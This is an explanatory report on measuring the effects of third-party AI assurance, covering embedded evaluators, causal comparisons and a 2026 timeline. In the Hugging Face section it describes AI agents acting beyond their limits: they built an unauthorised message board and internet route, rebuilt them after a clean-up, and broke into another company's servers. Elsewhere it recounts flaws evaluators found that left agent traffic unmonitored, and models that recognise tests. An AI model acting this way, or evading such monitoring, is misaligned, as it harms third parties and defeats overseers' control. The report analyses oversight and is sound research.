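# Measuring whether third-party AI assurance improves deployment practice, safeguards and public trust

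## What third-party AI assurance is and what it is claimed to do

In third-party AI assurance, a body independent of an AI developer tests or reviews the developer or its system and reports a judgement. The judgement may concern what a model can do (such as whether it could help a novice make a pathogen), how it behaves when it works unsupervised, or whether the developer follows its own safety rules. The practice is only a few years old. In the first half of 2023, METR, a research nonprofit then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a later blog post from AI Lab Watch, reported that METR seemed to have had no special access since then, and that other evaluators had little. By the end of 2026, outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and six companies had told the White House that they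 would each hire an external auditor by 31 December.

Advocates of third-party AI assurance expect it to change what developers do and what the public believes about them. It is hard to tell whether it does, partly because "assurance" covers both four days of testing before a launch and months of work inside a company's offices, and an effect found for one is weak evidence of an effect for the other.

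### Four kinds of outside scrutiny

Auditors classify evaluations by who carries them out. In a first-party evaluation, a developer tests its own product. In a second-party evaluation, the evaluator has a commercial stake in the product, and is typically a customer examining a supplier. A third-party evaluator has no such stake. Developers still do much of the testing of frontier models (the most capable ones) themselves, and they often publish some results in a system card, a report released with a new model. The distinction between second and third party can be unclear. Accenture, a consulting firm that supplies evaluators to Anthropic, also helps Anthropic promote its tools to businesses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

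Most third-party work so far has been model testing. The evaluator gives a model questions or tasks, usually through a software interface and without entering the developer's systems, and analyses the responses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risk, tested OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but it received four.

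When evaluators review a developer's own risk report, they look for flaws in the company's written argument about how much risk its models pose. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger from models that automate AI research. METR issued two versions, the second of which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. For an earlier review, in October 2025, METR drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such reviews can use evidence that no model test would produce, though the developer frames the question.

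Compliance audits compare a company's conduct with a written rule. Illinois' SB 315, a 2026 state law, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, including its requirement to publish a safety framework, which sets out the risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a risk threshold. Such an audit can find full compliance with a weak framework, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem.

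The newest form is the embedded assessment, in which evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically on its premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Embedded assessments vary in how much evaluators can examine directly. At OpenAI, the investigators could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

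### Who does the work, who pays and when it happens

The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, Andrew Freedman told NPR. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that lobbies for independent verification. METR focuses on what AI agents can do on their own and whether developers could keep control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which models covertly work against their developers, and SecureBio covers biology. Governments have their own evaluators, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commercial firms have also entered the field. In February 2025, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, chose the data company Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could take jointly designed tests with Scale and then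 decide whether to show the government the results.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, and commercial firms generally bill the company they examine. The nonprofits depend heavily on philanthropy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* described this funding in 2025 as unpredictable and too small for the demand, and proposed that frontier companies pay into a common fund started by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Funding has since improved for at least one evaluator, METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR does not take money from developers for its evaluations, but it accepts free access to models and free computing on them, and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the developers.

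AI models are usually tested in the short period between the end of training and release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting that leads up to the deployment decision, when the developer chooses to release, delay, restrict or withhold a model. Outside testers join this cycle late. They are typically notified 10 to 14 days before public release, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do. Problems found that late might still lead to an extra filter or a postponed launch, but they are unlikely to send a model back for months of retraining.

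A model can also do harm before release, because developers use their best models internally before they sell them. OpenAI's principles for third-party assessment, summarised in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* (September 2026), therefore provide for outside assessment during training and internal use as well as after release. They list four subjects: the company's arguments that a model is safe, its critical safeguards (such as refusal filters, access limits and monitoring), dangerous capabilities, and serious incidents.

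Developers have mostly decided whether their models are evaluated externally. In their safety frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". Any comparison of evaluated and unevaluated models must therefore account for the fact that companies chose which models to have evaluated.

### The arrangements of late 2026

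In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did. The terms took a month to settle. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic described three tiers of access.

| Tier | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator may publish |
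|---|---|---|
| First | A narrowly scoped investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Third | Access similar to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. SecureBio has only first-tier access, which it is using to check what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one for studying the effects of assurance, because if a company can block publication, the published findings may be more favorable than the full set.

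OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge of "employee-like access" on 12 September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms differ a good deal. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say in discussions only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Goodfire will also publish, but the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

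Several safety researchers thought this fell well short of the pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

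The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed on 29 September, spreads the practice beyond the two companies that had volunteered for it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* set out its four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives both sets of reports. The accord is voluntary, and it names neither a common auditor nor a method of testing. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complained in Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, that it leaves open who counts as an auditor. (Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so a stricter definition would suit it.)

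On 3 December the signatories agreed to have an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also aim to have held their first board reviews by the January date. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything.

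Evaluators have also tried to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, maintains AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that cover independence, access and transparency. It bars developers from exercising organisational or financial control over evaluators and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Each published evaluation comes with a checklist. Outsiders learned from one of these that SecureBio had four days with Astra, although according to AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 days. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have adopted the standard, but it does not bind developers, so for now its main use is to show when evaluators have worked under bad conditions.

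The AI Evaluator Forum asks for more when evaluators are embedded in a company. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for access equal to that of the company's highly privileged employees, direct communication with the company's board, and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

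*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and an assessment of the organisation as a whole. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of January 2026 at AAL-1, recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Embedded assessments have since given auditors deeper access, but a six-day visit without access to the model in question falls far short of what an auditor would need to rule out deception.

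### The claims for and against

Supporters say that outsiders find problems developers miss. Charnock and colleagues make this case for embedded assessments, and their best evidence is the March pilot at Anthropic, which found vulnerabilities that were new to the company. Developers accept the point in principle. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists supplementing a company's expertise as one purpose of third-party assessment, along with confirming the company's claims and adding independent methods. However, a new finding leads to a new safeguard only if someone at the company acts on it.

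The second claim is that developers behave better when someone will check their work. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, described the problem at a 2024 Princeton CITP workshop: companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Amodei has defended embedded evaluators as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements that would make such checks more effective. The evaluator would report publicly at least once a quarter and list the recommendations that the company has not addressed. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, the company would publish which recommendations it will adopt, and serious disputes would go to the board. Hardly any of this was in place when they wrote, so the early pilots are a weak test of the claim.

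Third-party assurance is also claimed to improve trust. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. The UK institute (AISI) likewise credits third-party evaluators with a crucial role in "promoting trusted adoption of AI". The difference between calibrated trust and adoption matters for measurement, because wider adoption is good only if the systems are trustworthy, and calibrating trust would sometimes mean lowering it.

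The opponents fall into more than one camp. Business groups have mostly opposed mandatory audits as premature or wasteful. Many of their positions appear in NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability. TechNet, a technology trade association, called mandatory third-party auditing premature. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, thought such audits were an immature way to detect bias. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is a serious sum for a small firm but not for a frontier developer. These comments were about AI in general and predate embedded assessment, so they apply only partly to it.

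The concern about immature methods has held up better than the concern about cost. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less accurate as systems grow more complex, and other researchers fear that models now recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) adds that giving evaluators access does not by itself make their results useful.

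A related objection is that outside assurance duplicates internal work. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted government to let industry assess itself, as did the Developers Alliance. If they are right, external evaluators should mostly report problems that developers already know about or would soon have found. The vulnerabilities found in the March pilot are evidence against the strong version of this view, although one pilot cannot show how often evaluators find such problems.

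The harshest critics want more independence, and fear that weak assurance gives developers credibility they have not earned. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has loopholes that let captured evaluations appear independent. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the November agreements, arguing that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors may see and whom they may question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Some evaluators partly agree. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published six weeks before Apollo's own agreement with OpenAI, says that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators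 lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

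## Defining the effect and the comparison

Apollo is concerned that embedded evaluations could leave decisions unchanged. To measure the effect of third-party assurance, a researcher has to compare what a developer did with what it would have done without the evaluator. Counting reports or recommendations isn't enough, because a developer that fixes a flaw after an evaluator reports it might have fixed it anyway.

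Statisticians write this comparison with two quantities. Let Y be an outcome, such as the number of serious flaws that a developer fixes before releasing a model. Y(1) is the value of Y if an outside evaluation takes place. Y(0) is its value, for the same developer, model and period, if the evaluation does not take place. The additional effect is the difference:

additional effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

Researchers can't observe both quantities, because a developer releases a given model once and either hosted the evaluation or didn't. If it did, they can observe Y(1) but not Y(0), the counterfactual, and better record-keeping would not change that. They have to estimate Y(0) from a stand-in, such as another developer, an earlier year or a forecast by someone who knew the company's plans. The estimate is only as good as the stand-in's resemblance to the same release without the evaluation.

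At least some developers of assurance methods accept this standard. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, define a method as effective to the extent that one can establish a causal relationship between using it and getting the desired effects. Their method consists of interviews, a scoring rubric and a report template, and they tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. The interviews revealed real problems. For example, a designer of the tagging tool said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". But the firm had decommissioned the tool before the first interview, so no finding could affect the decision to deploy it, and Y(1) and Y(0) were equal for that outcome.

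Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They think a true test would be randomised and would involve helping organisations carry out the recommendations, then repeating the assessment over time to see whether the systems improved more than under another approach or the status quo.

### What the question has to specify

"Does assurance work?" has no answer until whoever is asking fixes the treatment, the comparison, the outcome and the period.

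The treatment is the assurance itself, described in enough detail that someone else could repeat it. Charnock and colleagues list many of the ways it can vary. Evaluators may get access to infrastructure, staff, documents or a mix of these. They may come when the developer invites them, on a schedule, after an incident or unannounced, and they may stay for a fixed time or indefinitely. The public may learn nothing, learn only that a review took place, or get a summary or a detailed report. An exit clause may let the developer block the findings. These terms affect how assurance could change a developer's behavior. An evaluator who cannot publish cannot create public pressure, and a single visit announced in advance gives a developer little reason to behave better for the rest of the year.

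The treatment agreed can also differ from the treatment delivered. SecureBio, for example, got four of its five promised days with Astra. A study could reasonably estimate either the effect of a developer promising five days or the effect of four days of testing, and the two may differ.

The comparison is whatever would have happened instead. Three candidates matter in practice:

- No testing by anyone. This gives the largest effects, but it is unrealistic for frontier developers, which all test their own models to some degree.
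- Internal testing only. This is the right comparison for deciding whether outsiders add anything.
- Weaker assurance, such as a few days of testing through a software interface. This is the right comparison for deciding whether embedded access is worth its extra cost. It will matter more as assurance becomes normal, because once every signatory of the White House accord has an auditor there will be few unaudited frontier developers left to compare with.

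The outcome must be defined whether or not the evaluation happens. This means the effect can't be measured directly by the uptake rate, a popular measure of the share of an evaluator's recommendations that a developer carries out. A developer with no evaluator has no recommendations to carry out, so it has no uptake rate to compare. The number of serious flaws still present at release is defined in both cases, even if it is harder to count.

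Finally, the measurement period matters because effects can shrink or grow over time. A developer might have found a flaw itself a month after the assessor did, or a report may have no influence until a legislator reads it.

Suppose a developer already tests its own agent-monitoring system, and two outsiders then attack it for three weeks and publish a detailed report. A usable question might be how many fewer ways around the system remain six months later than if the developer's own staff had spent those three weeks attacking it. The question is narrow, and answering it would reveal little about biological risk or public trust, but a researcher would at least know what counts as an answer.

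### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator reports 20 problems with a model shortly before release. The developer would have found 8 of them by itself before release. It fixes 15 of the 20, including 9 that it would not have found before release. It would have fixed 3 of those 9 soon after release anyway, for instance because users complained.

| | Developer would have found before release | New to the developer | Total |
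|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Fixed before release | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Fixed by release without the evaluator | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fixed a few months later without the evaluator | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The naive effect is 15 fixes, the figure an evaluator or developer would most likely publicize. At release, Y(1) is 15 and Y(0) is 6, so the additional effect is 9. A few months later, Y(1) is still 15 but Y(0) has risen to 9, so the lasting effect is 6.

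The uptake rate cannot show any of this. It is 75% overall (15 of 20), and the same among the problems the developer would have found by itself (6 of 8) and the new ones (9 of 12). If the developer would have found all 20 problems by itself and fixed the same 15, the uptake rate would still be 75%, but the additional effect would be zero.

The 3 fixes not counted in the lasting effect still had some value. If each came two months earlier than it would have otherwise, the evaluation spared users six problem-months of exposure. For a flaw that lets novices get help with a pathogen, fixing it two months earlier might be most of the benefit.

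The example makes two assumptions that could be wrong. It assumes that the developer would have fixed the same 6 known problems without outside scrutiny. If it would have left 2 of them unfixed, Y(0) at release falls to 4 and the additional effect rises to 11. It also assumes that fixing the 9 new problems didn't displace other fixes. If the engineers would otherwise have fixed 2 flaws that the evaluator never saw, the net gain at release is 7.

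The effect also depends on the comparison. The effect at release is 15 compared with no testing by anyone, so the naive figure is correct for that comparison, though few people are asking about it. The effect of the fuller evaluation is 5 compared with a four-day test that would have led to 4 of the 9 new fixes.

The 8 is the hardest number to get in a real case, as METR's March pilot at Anthropic shows. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting caused Anthropic's system to misclassify traffic from internal agents, which made monitoring of that traffic much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is decent evidence that embedded evaluators can find things that remote ones would miss, but much weaker evidence that they can find things internal testing would miss, since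 Anthropic's own staff have that knowledge.

In the same pilot, METR found a bug that left some agents' calls to other agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. METR's finding very likely prompted the fix, given how quickly it followed, but nobody knows how long the bug would otherwise have gone unfixed.

### How assurance could change behaviour

The worked example covers only one way assurance can have an effect. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) describes many more, from giving safety research more time to helping regulators write standards. Apollo was setting up as an auditor at the time, so it had an interest in arguing for auditing. The four pathways that matter most for measurement are discovery, anticipation, outside pressure and spread.

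Discovery is the pathway in the example. Apollo argues that outsiders add to it partly because internal auditors may go easy on colleagues they don't want to slow down, and partly because several independent checks miss less than one does. Suppose internal testing catches 60% of serious flaws and outside testing catches 50%. If the two miss flaws independently, together they catch 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%, so the outsiders add 20 percentage points. If the outsiders use the same methods and catch only flaws that the insiders also catch, they add nothing. An evaluator's hit rate is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds unless one also knows how far its findings overlap with the developer's.

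Anticipation can have an effect before the evaluator arrives. A developer that expects an audit, and expects consequences for failing it, may take more care in training and releasing models. Apollo suggested that the mere existence of auditors might raise safety slightly. This effect is hard to measure because problems fixed before the audit don't appear in its findings. If the developer in the example fixes 5 of the 20 problems in the week before the visit, the evaluator reports 15, and the evaluation looks less useful in a study that counts findings. To capture anticipation, a researcher has to start measuring when the developer learns of the review and compare it with a developer that expects none. Apollo also warned of the opposite effect, that developers might do less safety work of their own because they rely on auditors to catch mistakes.

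Outside pressure on developers begins when audit findings are published. In 2023 Apollo noted that auditors could make only non-binding recommendations. Where that is still true, a published finding puts pressure on a developer only if customers, employees, journalists or legislators care about it. A study that stops at release will usually miss this pressure, and a study of confidential reviews will miss it entirely.

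Good practices can spread to developers that nobody reviewed. Apollo expected auditors who work with several labs to pool good practices and share lessons that are not sensitive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a commercial route. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He offers no data, and the story reflects well on his company, but the mechanism is plausible.

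When a review of one developer also changes practice at another, a study that compares the two will understate the review's effect. Suppose two developers each have 10 safeguards. A review leads one of them to add 4, and the other copies 3 of these. Comparing them afterwards (14 against 13) gives an effect of 1 safeguard, although the review led to 7 additions across the two. The more the second developer copies, the more the comparison understates the effect.

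Which pathways a study captures depends on its comparison:

| Comparison | Discovery | Anticipation | Outside pressure | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance against no testing | Captures it, but also credits assurance with what internal tests would find | Captures it if the comparison developer expects no review | Captures it if the period runs past publication | Misses it |
| Assurance against internal testing only | Captures what outsiders add | As above | As above | Misses it |
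| Stronger against weaker assurance | Captures what deeper access adds | Captures only the extra caution | Captures only what better publication rights add | Misses it |
| Reviewed against unreviewed model at one company | Captures most of it | Mostly misses it, since the same staff work on both | Mostly misses it | Misses it |
| An industry with assurance against one without | Captures it | Captures it | Captures it | Captures it |

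There is only one frontier AI industry, so the last row is hard to put into practice, even though it looks ideal. A researcher could compare the industry with its own past, but the comparison would also include the effects of everything else that has changed since then.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

A before-and-after comparison uses the developer's own past as the stand-in for Y(0). This fails when the same event prompts both the review and the fixes. A company whose model has just done something alarming will usually bring in outside reviewers and repair its systems in the same weeks, so the repairs look like a result of the review.

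Chance adds to the problem. Suppose a developer averages 3 serious incidents a quarter, with substantial random variation, and calls in evaluators after a quarter with 7. The next quarter will probably be closer to 3 even if the evaluators have no effect. This regression to the mean makes almost any intervention look effective if people use it only after a bad period.

The rules also change while the evaluators work. Developers revise their safety frameworks, often for several reasons at once, and legislators pass new laws. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The law's audit requirement starts only in 2028, but a developer might start tightening its practices well before then to prepare. Anyone who compares a developer's conduct in June with its conduct in October has to allow for such changes.

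Before-and-after comparisons can also make assurance look harmful, because outsiders who look for incidents bring more of them to light. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR's arrival would have appeared to cause a sharp rise in incidents if a researcher had counted those publicly known before and after that report.

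Comparisons between companies are prone to selection bias. Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary review exposes a developer to legal and reputational risks that its rivals avoid by staying out. Developers that volunteer are therefore likely to be unusually careful or unusually confident about what the evaluators will find. One expert interviewed by Kim and colleagues, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, which suggests that volunteers are unusual, at least outside the frontier labs.

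Some invented figures make the size of the problem clear. Say a careful developer would have 12 safeguards without a review and 14 with one, and a careless developer would have 5 without and 7 with. The review adds 2 in either case. But only the careful developer volunteers, so a researcher sees 14 safeguards at the reviewed company and 5 at the other. The observed gap splits into two parts:

observed gap = [Y(1) − Y(0) at the reviewed developer] + [Y(0) at the reviewed developer − Y(0) at the unreviewed one]

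9 = (14 − 12) + (12 − 5) = 2 + 7

Most of the gap existed before any review. The bias can also go the other way. If a developer is reviewed because it had a serious failure, its Y(0) may be lower than its rivals'. Suppose it had 4 safeguards before the review and 6 after, while an unreviewed rival with no such failure has 8. The review would appear to have removed 2 safeguards when it added 2. Controlling for size or revenue would not fix either error, because the confounder is how careful or unlucky the company is, which outsiders can't measure well.

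Published assessments are a further selected group, because some evaluators need the developer's approval to publish. Experts have also raised concerns that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Charnock and colleagues note that the terms of the OpenAI investigation let the company redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. Even if neither company suppressed anything, readers cannot tell how complete the record is.

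The likely direction of the bias depends on which problems developers would rather hide. In the earlier example, the developer fixed 15 of 20 problems. If it let the evaluator publish all 15 but blocked publication of 4 of the 5 it did not fix, the public would see an uptake rate of 15 out of 16, or 94%, when the true rate was 75%. A developer might instead prefer to keep embarrassing flaws quiet after fixing them, and the published record would then understate what assurance achieved.

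### From the Hugging Face incident to new evaluator access

Nearly all of these difficulties appear in the events of July to October 2026. That period began with a serious failure at OpenAI and ended with outside evaluators having more access than ever before. An advocate of assurance could argue that METR changed the industry by investigating and publishing, and that may be partly true.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the failure, which happened while the company was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. During training runs in May and June, agents had already turned an internal service for installing software into an unauthorised message board and a route to the internet. A security clean-up in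 early July removed both, but agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks soon restored them, looked for solutions on other companies' systems, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

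The sequence below draws on OpenAI's account, METR's dated list of its own work, a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the message board and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | METR publishes its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that later plays a minor part in the attack |
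| 11–12 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | METR publishes its view of how outsiders should investigate such incidents |
| July–August | METR and Redwood Research spend six days at OpenAI |
| 10 August | A member of Congress questions Anthropic about similar incidents with its own models |
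| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports |
| 12 September | Amodei commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman follows |
| 29 September | Companies sign the White House accord |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's new access |
| 22 October | METR publishes a test of OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents |

In the worked example, an OpenAI team had seen the warning signs in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people who handled the security response in early July did not know what the message board meant. They rebuilt the software service, which incidentally wiped the board, and restarted the tests. The agents soon built another board. A researcher could correctly class this as a problem the developer "would have found anyway", but that would not show that the developer would have fixed it.

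OpenAI's safeguards are the obvious outcome to examine first. By 26 August the company had paused a form of training on its latest models and was building more isolated test environments. It had begun requiring automated monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and evaluation where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. A before-and-after comparison around METR's visit would therefore show a large improvement, but OpenAI attributes the changes to the incident and, separately, to the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model. It credits the security company CrowdStrike with helping to validate its findings, and mentions METR and Redwood only to say that they published their own report.

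OpenAI's explanation is self-interested, since few companies like to say that outsiders made them act. But the timing supports it, because the pause came before METR published and so cannot have been caused by pressure from the published report. OpenAI might have acted partly because it knew that three outsiders would soon describe the same events in public. Still, its models had just hacked another company and it had another powerful model on the way, so it had ample reason to act without outside pressure. For the August safeguards, Y(0), the outcome without third-party assurance, was therefore probably close to Y(1), the outcome with it.

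METR probably made more difference to what the public knew. OpenAI would have published some account anyway. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the company planned to do so within weeks, and that security researchers and executives were pressing it to share its findings. METR's effect is therefore the difference between what the public learned from both accounts and what it would have learned from OpenAI's alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how the agents reasoned and worked together. It put the number involved at around 1,200 and described some that spoke of "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). OpenAI's technical report covered the full two months in less depth, as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were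 kept on a short leash* noted, while the company had limited METR to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI might also have written a less candid report if METR had not been writing one, but outsiders cannot check this.

Advocates would most like to credit assurance with the September commitments, and there is some evidence for a link. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and he links to METR's report when he describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". He had clearly absorbed the report's findings, or at least wanted readers to. Altman made a matching pledge within a day, in reply to the essay, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This looks like the spread pathway, though both companies had been through similar troubles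 and might have reached the same view separately.

Amodei's essay has too many other possible explanations to give METR's report much of the credit with any confidence. His other reason is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which METR's investigation did not cover. Anthropic had also disclosed incidents in July, and on 2 September Representative Casar told the company that its answers to his questions were insufficient. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* places the essay days after Anthropic researchers had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* adds that China was too far behind for the proposal to threaten the West's lead in AI, and mentions the cynical reading that the essay was marketing for Anthropic's share sale. Outlook India's *Why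 AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also notes the company's confidential draft filing for the sale. These explanations could all be true at once, which makes it harder to say how much each contributed.

Anthropic had also hosted the first embedded assessment in March, before these events, so it may simply be a developer that tends to volunteer. METR had argued in July for broad outside access after serious incidents, and this advocacy could have mattered even if nobody had read its report on OpenAI. A study that used the August report as the treatment would attribute any effect of the advocacy to the report.

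The same confusion could affect any study of what METR's new access achieves. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic, after its own incidents, extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. Amodei's September essay links to that post, so the change came at least a month before METR's access began. A researcher who compared the winter with a summer baseline would credit METR with work that Anthropic had already done.

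METR's October test of OpenAI's monitoring gives somewhat clearer evidence about the discovery of flaws. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system and found vulnerabilities that METR describes as novel. The test probably came after the August changes, when OpenAI had strong reason to look for such flaws itself and had moved staff onto security and alignment. If so, it is harder to argue that outsiders merely duplicate internal work. To estimate the test's additional effect, we would still need to know how many of the vulnerabilities OpenAI has closed, and how many its own staff would have found by now.

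## Measuring changes in deployment decisions

When an outside evaluator finds a flaw in a monitoring system, the developer can fix it without changing its plans for any model. Many supporters of third-party assurance hope that an alarming result will also stop a release, postpone it or limit who gets the model. To tell whether a result had this effect, a researcher needs to know what the developer planned before the evaluator reported. Release dates are public, but developers seldom publish those earlier plans.

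### What to record

A yes-or-no record of releases would miss most of what developers decide. Six outcomes cover the main choices.

| Outcome | What to record | Where the evidence lies | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Date, version and safeguards | System cards | Versions the developer dropped on the way |
| Delay | Days between planned and actual release | Company statements, press reports, decision minutes | The planned date and the reason for the slip |
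| Staged access | Who gets the model, and in what order | System cards, rules of access programmes | How many people each stage admits |
| Restricted uses | Tasks the developer blocks for ordinary users | Usage policies, system cards | Exact filter settings |
| Limits on internal use | Which staff and workloads may use the model, and from when | Safety frameworks, decision minutes, embedded evaluators | Nearly everything, unless the company volunteers it |
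| Cancellation | Whether the version ever reached users | Company statements, press reports | Models cancelled before outsiders knew of them |

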